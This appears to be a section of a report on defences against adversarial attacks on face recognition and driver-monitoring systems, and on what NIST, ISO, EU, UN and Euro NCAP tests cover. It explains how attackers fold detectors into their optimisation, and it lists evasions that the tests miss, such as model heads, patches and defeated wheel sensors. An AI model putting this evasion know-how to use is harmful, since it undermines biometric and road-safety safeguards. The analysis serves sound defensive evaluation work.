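The organisers of the competition built all of the calculated noise on a separate copy of ArcFace. No entry faced an attacker who had studied it, and the same is true of FaceGuard's results. That matters because an attacker can add a known defence to the calculation. To dodge a match and a detector at the same time, they look for an image x′ that minimises

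S( f(x′), e_self ) + c · D(x′)

where f(x′) is the image's embedding, e_self is their enrolled embedding, D(x′) is the detector's estimate of the chance that the image is an attack, and c sets the balance between the two. The detector is itself a neural network, so it supplies the gradient needed to fool it. The extra condition may force the attacker to use more noise, and a good test measures how much more.

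Attackers can account for a filter by computing the embedding of the filtered image, just as they can account for alignment. LowKey already includes a blurred copy of the photo in its calculation, so a blur filter would be a weak defence against it.

Results from other image classifiers are a good reason to be cautious about these defences. Wu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both note that many defences failed once attackers adapted to them, and Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that they had bypassed ten detection methods. Even an adaptive attack can be too weak if the attacker chooses poor settings, so a failed attack never proves that a defence is safe.

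Adversarial training can also create a false sense of security by making a network's gradients misleading, so that attacks using those gradients fail while attacks built on another network still work. Liao tried to avoid this by training two age classifiers on each other's attacked images. One network's accuracy rose from 16.25% to 43.25% on attacks transferred from its partner, but only from 8.79% to 12.56% on white-box attacks, and its accuracy on clean photos fell from 59.08% to 51.77%. On attacks from a third network not used in the training, its accuracy rose only from 22.59% to 29.19%.

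### Mathematical guarantees

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines a certificate as a radius, calculated for one input, within which no change can alter the classifier's answer. A certificate would therefore end the contest between attackers and defenders, at least for small changes.

Randomised smoothing can provide such a radius for a classifier, but an embedding has no classes to vote for. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), a defence for image search, averages the embeddings of many noisy copies instead. Such an average can change only slowly. If each embedding has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then an attack of size d can change the product a · b of the average and an enrolled embedding by at most

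√(2/π) · d / σ

where d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a certificate from the same property for networks that learn new categories from a few examples.

These guarantees are very small for a face. Suppose σ is 0.25, which is heavy noise, and a dodger has to lower the score from 0.65 to 0.30. The formula guarantees safety up to d = 0.11. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of an aligned face, that is about a seventh of one brightness level, whereas a typical noise attack uses 8 levels. The recogniser may well withstand more, since the formula gives only a minimum. The averaging also takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each image.

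Pérez and colleagues added random noise to the face generator's latent code rather than to the pixels. The few guarantees they obtained therefore cover semantic edits, that is, changes in age, pose or glasses.

Patches need a different method, because a single sticker changes the image by more than any such radius. Wang and colleagues list several certified defences against patches, including PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the classifier's answers. If one cover hides the whole patch, the classifier processes the picture without it. PatchCleanser's guarantee is for image classification, and applying the idea to faces would be hard, because a cover large enough to hide an adversarial face mask would also hide the nose and mouth.

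### Checks around the recogniser

The owner of a system can also make the attacker defeat something other than the recogniser. Few experiments have tested these measures against optimised patterns, so much of this table follows from how each measure works:

| Measure | Can stop | Can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | Printed photos, faces on screens, many masks | Make-up or projected light on a live face |
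| Depth sensing | Flat photos and screens, and flat patterns if the match uses the face's shape | A mask of the right shape |
| Near-infrared camera | Patterns that depend on visible colour | Infrared-absorbing ink, reflective tape |
| Several frames | Patterns that work only at one angle | Patterns designed for many angles |
| Second sensor in a car | A fake face on its own | A fake face plus a hand or weight on the wheel |
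| Human review | Invisible noise that makes a stranger match | Dodging that raises no alert, good morphs |

A liveness check can also catch some adversarial accessories. *Face De-Identification* gives this as one reason researchers moved from flat accessories to three-dimensional ones. But many liveness checks are neural networks that work on the camera's picture, so an attacker can account for them when computing the attack, as with any other detector. Depth sensing is harder to defeat because the attacker has to build a physical shape. None of these camera checks helps if someone can replace the camera's output with a prepared file, unless the system can verify where the file came from.

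The value of extra frames depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an impersonator's pattern produces a match in 30% of frames, independently of the other frames. If a door opens after one match in ten frames, the impersonator gets in about 97% of the time. If the door requires eight matches out of ten, the impersonator gets in about 0.2% of the time, while an employee who matches in 95% of frames still gets in about 99% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, so a pattern that suits the lighting could match in nearly all of them. A watchlist camera should instead react to a single good match, but this also increases false alerts.

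In a car, a second sensor is most useful if it measures something about the driver that a fake face cannot affect. The driver's steering corrections could reveal drowsiness even with a model head in front of the camera, but not while the car is steering itself. A heart-rate sensor would keep measuring the real driver, but it would not detect that an alert driver was reading a phone.

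## What official tests and laws check

No official test of face software or driver monitoring is known to use optimised adversarial examples. Tests of face software use ordinary photos, fake faces and morphs, while tests of cars use drivers who follow instructions. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, but its duty to guard against them does not apply yet.

### Recognition tests

Developers send NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on photos the developers have never seen. Its recognition tests measure false matches and missed matches, and some cover difficult conditions such as ageing or face masks. Most people in the photos were not trying to fool an algorithm, so a good result is little evidence that the software resists attacks. In the FaceGuard experiments, for example, ArcFace was almost perfect on ordinary pairs of photos but failed on most attacked pairs.

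NIST could add some attacks without the developers' help, by building adversarial images on public models and measuring how well they transfer to the developers' software. White-box attacks would be harder to add, because they require access to a model's internals, which are hard to extract from compiled software.

### Fake faces and their two error rates

The international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107, whose third part covers testing. It defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is calculated separately for each type of fake, k:

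APCER(k) = (attacks of type k classified as genuine) / (all attacks of type k)

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers honest users:

BPCER = (genuine presentations classified as attacks) / (all genuine presentations)

Separate rates matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a detector rejects all 900 printed photos in a test but accepts 50 of 100 silicone masks, it misses 5% of attacks overall, while its APCER for masks is 50%.

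The standard counts any presentation meant to interfere with a biometric system as an attack, which is broad enough to include adversarial glasses. But testers choose which fakes to use, so a laboratory can follow the standard without testing an optimised pattern. A live person can wear such glasses, so a laboratory has to test the detector and recogniser together to measure the risk.

NIST's test of fake-face detectors follows this standard, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems*. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) reported the results for software that uses ordinary two-dimensional images and does not require the person to blink or move.

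A press release from the software company Aware, reposted by GuruFocus, gives the report's main figures. All 82 algorithms tried to detect impersonation, and 27 also tried to detect evasion, also called dodging. The test used about 20,000 attack attempts in nine categories and 21,000 genuine presentations.

Results depended heavily on the type of fake. One company's algorithm accepted almost no printed photos or screens as genuine (an APCER near zero), according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. Silicone masks were harder to detect, and Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the mask test. It treats 5% as the limit for practical use. Both articles draw on announcements by companies that did well.

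NIST did not disclose every type of fake, so that developers would build detectors that work broadly. The undisclosed types could include an optimised pattern, but there appears to be no public evidence that they do.

### Morphs and injected video

NIST also tests morph detectors, both on a single suspect photo and with a trusted photo for comparison. In guidance published in August 2025, it reported that the best single-photo detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs made with software they had trained on, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. With unfamiliar morphing software, detection could fall well below 40%. Detectors that also had a trusted photo were more consistent, and the best caught 72% to 90% of morphs. These results don't show how well the detectors would perform if a forger added noise calculated to fool them.

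In 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification on video injected in place of the camera's picture during remote identity checks. Work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, followed.

A reliable injection check would also stop many digital adversarial attacks without having to recognise the noise, because it looks for signs that the picture did not come from the camera. But passing an injection-detection test does not show that the recogniser can withstand an altered image. The check also gives no protection when a service accepts uploaded photos, or when the attacker wears the pattern in front of a real camera.

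### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "adversarial examples". The same article covers poisoned training data, which the white-tape attack on gaze estimation relied on. It sets no perturbation budget, list of attacks or maximum attack success rate against which a system could be tested.

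The high-risk category includes remote biometric identification, such as checking passers-by against a watchlist. It excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, so these duties would not cover phones like those RealAI unlocked with printed glasses.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote identification match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

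If each reviewer made errors at the passport officers' rate of 14%, they would both accept the same wrong match about 2% of the time, or more often if the same lookalikes fooled both. The rule doesn't protect against dodging, because the reviewers then have no match to verify.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to remote biometric identification and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products (Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

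Even after that later date, cars remain under vehicle law rather than directly under Article 15. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. For now, the tests for driver monitoring come from those rules.

### Europe's drowsiness warning

The EU's mandatory drowsiness test provides almost no evidence about attacks on face-analysis systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires the warning system to monitor how the car is driven for signs of drowsiness, such as fewer small steering corrections or more drifting within the lane. The system must work without biometric information, including facial recognition. Manufacturers may add other measurements, such as physiological ones, to make it more reliable.

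The manufacturer tests the drowsiness warning system on at least ten people, who rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. The system must warn the driver at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may warn at level 7. If lighting affects the system, it must detect at least one drowsy driver by day and one by night.

A system can pass by detecting more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or at least 35% in tests on an open road. The pass mark is low because the European Commission chose a level it considered attainable with immature technology. An approval laboratory then runs a test that the manufacturer proposes, but neither stage includes a driver trying to fool the system.

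### Europe's distraction warning

The distraction warning has to monitor the driver's gaze, so attacks on cameras matter much more here. On 7 July 2026, it became compulsory for all new vehicles sold in the EU, according to *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* (Norman, 2026). The rule had applied to new vehicle types since July 2024.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) describe a test in which the driver looks at up to 14 places, including their lap, the passenger footwell and the infotainment screen. The system must normally warn after the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. The test allows another half-second for measurement error.

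The test requires only one driver. By default, that person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, though the manufacturer may choose to allow these. The test covers day and night conditions but minimizes the effect of sunlight. The manufacturer must separately provide evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, and declare the system's limitations.

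The system fails only if it misses the same glance in the original test and in two repeats. Suppose it misses 20% of glances at random, and the laboratory tests all 14 places at two speeds. The chance of three misses in a row at any one place and speed is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of passing the whole test is then

(1 − 0.008)²⁸ ≈ 80%

Real misses would probably cluster at particular places, which would make failure more likely.

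The regulation's closest approach to addressing deception is its rule on blocked sensors. The system must show a failure warning if its sensor is persistently obscured, and it must at least detect when no light reaches the sensor. A model head or a patch on the driver's face would not trigger that minimum check, because plenty of light would still reach the sensor, and the spot check does not use either of them.

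The manufacturer may also let the distraction warning switch off automatically while the car is steering and controlling its speed, provided the assistance system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. Drivers have used model heads during this kind of assisted driving.

In March 2026, UN members adopted two regulations based on the EU's drowsiness and distraction rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records a vote of 35 to 0 for the distraction rule. Both regulations were due to enter into force on 20 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026). Countries that apply them will also have tests designed mainly for drivers who aren't trying to fool the system.

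### Sunglasses, hats and a hand over the camera

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, tests driver monitoring under more varied conditions than EU law requires. The scheme is voluntary, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), so a car can go on sale without earning its points. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives driver monitoring 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement.

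To earn points, the system must work for drivers aged from about 16 to 80, for all six skin types on a standard scale, and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. It must also work in light from 1 to 100,000 lux, and when the driver has a beard or wears clear glasses or a medical face mask. Manufacturers show most of this in a dossier.

The requirement is weaker when the driver wears dark sunglasses, a hat or thick eyelash make-up, or has a long fringe over the eyes. In these cases, the system is allowed to stop working if it notifies the driver within ten seconds. Sunglasses count as dark if they pass less than 15% of the light that the camera uses, so a pair that looks black to people may be clear to an infrared camera.

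Laboratories then check a sample of these claims. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the driver to wear a cap, brimless hat, dark sunglasses or face mask, chosen at random, in each warning and intervention test. The driver looks away or closes their eyes, and the laboratory times the car's response. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the driver also blocks its view for at least ten seconds by placing a hand on top of the steering wheel.

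These checks are useful, but they test whether the system detects that its view of the driver is poor. An adversarial patch or a model head can produce a wrong result from a clear image, so nothing prompts the system to report a fault. The procedure includes no fake heads, screens or calculated patterns. The laboratory also avoids driving towards or away from direct sun, although the separate public-road drive may include harsher light.

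### Cars that steer themselves

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule for assisted driving, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires manufacturers to take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver and unauthorised changes to software or hardware. After the reports from China, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that model heads are unforeseeable. But the clause doesn't list specific tricks or set a pass mark.

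The regulation's original text also requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and their gaze. If the driver looks away, the car must give a warning within 5 seconds and a stronger one within another 3. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start coming to a safe stop within another 10 seconds, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away.

Fooling the camera alone would give the driver little extra time. The system must normally prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with no hands on it, but may wait 10 seconds if it classifies the driver as watching the road. It must strengthen the prompt within 10 seconds and begin stopping the car within another 10. A driver using a model head with no hands on the wheel would therefore have about 30 seconds, far less than the half-hour drive reported in China. A driver who also defeated the wheel sensor could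 continue for longer.

Newer versions of UN R171 may rely more on the camera. In January 2026, a UN working group approved draft amendments that would strengthen driver monitoring but also extend hands-off driving, and sent them to a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the other changes would make these systems too much like automated driving. During hands-off driving, the system has one less check against a fake face.

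### The United States and China

For driver monitoring, the United States has relied more on recalls than on an approval test. Manufacturers there certify their own cars instead of getting approval before sale. In 2021 Congress told the road safety regulator to require technology to prevent impaired driving in new cars. In a January 2024 notice, the regulator asked for information about possible technologies, including driver monitoring, but did not propose a test.

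In January 2026, China was developing a national standard corresponding to UN Regulation 171. Its representative asked the UN working group whether there was evidence that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety faults. China has also used recalls, including one in August 2026 that required Tesla to add camera monitoring.

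### What the tests cover

| System | Official test or rule | Attacks covered | Attacks not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | NIST recognition tests | None, though some tests include ordinary face masks | Calculated noise, adversarial glasses, make-up and light |
| Fake-face detection | ISO/IEC 30107 and NIST's 2023 test | Prints, screens, silicone masks | Optimised patterns (not required by ISO, not known to be in NIST's test) |
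| Morph detection | NIST morph test | Morphs from several kinds of software | Noise calculated to fool the detector |
| Remote identity checks | CEN/TS 18099 | Files injected in place of the camera's picture | Altered uploads, patterns worn at a real camera |
| Remote identification in the EU | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Adversarial examples, as a general duty | No specific attack that a system must withstand |
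| Drowsiness warning | EU Regulation 2021/1341 | None | Attacks on cameras or other sensors |
| Distraction warning | EU Regulation 2023/2590 | A sensor that receives no light | Model heads, screens, patches, altered camera feeds |
| Driver monitoring rating | Euro NCAP, 2026 | A hand blocking the camera | Model heads, screens, patches, altered camera feeds |
| Assisted driving | UN Regulation 171 | Foreseeable misuse and tampering, as a general duty | No specific trick named in that duty |
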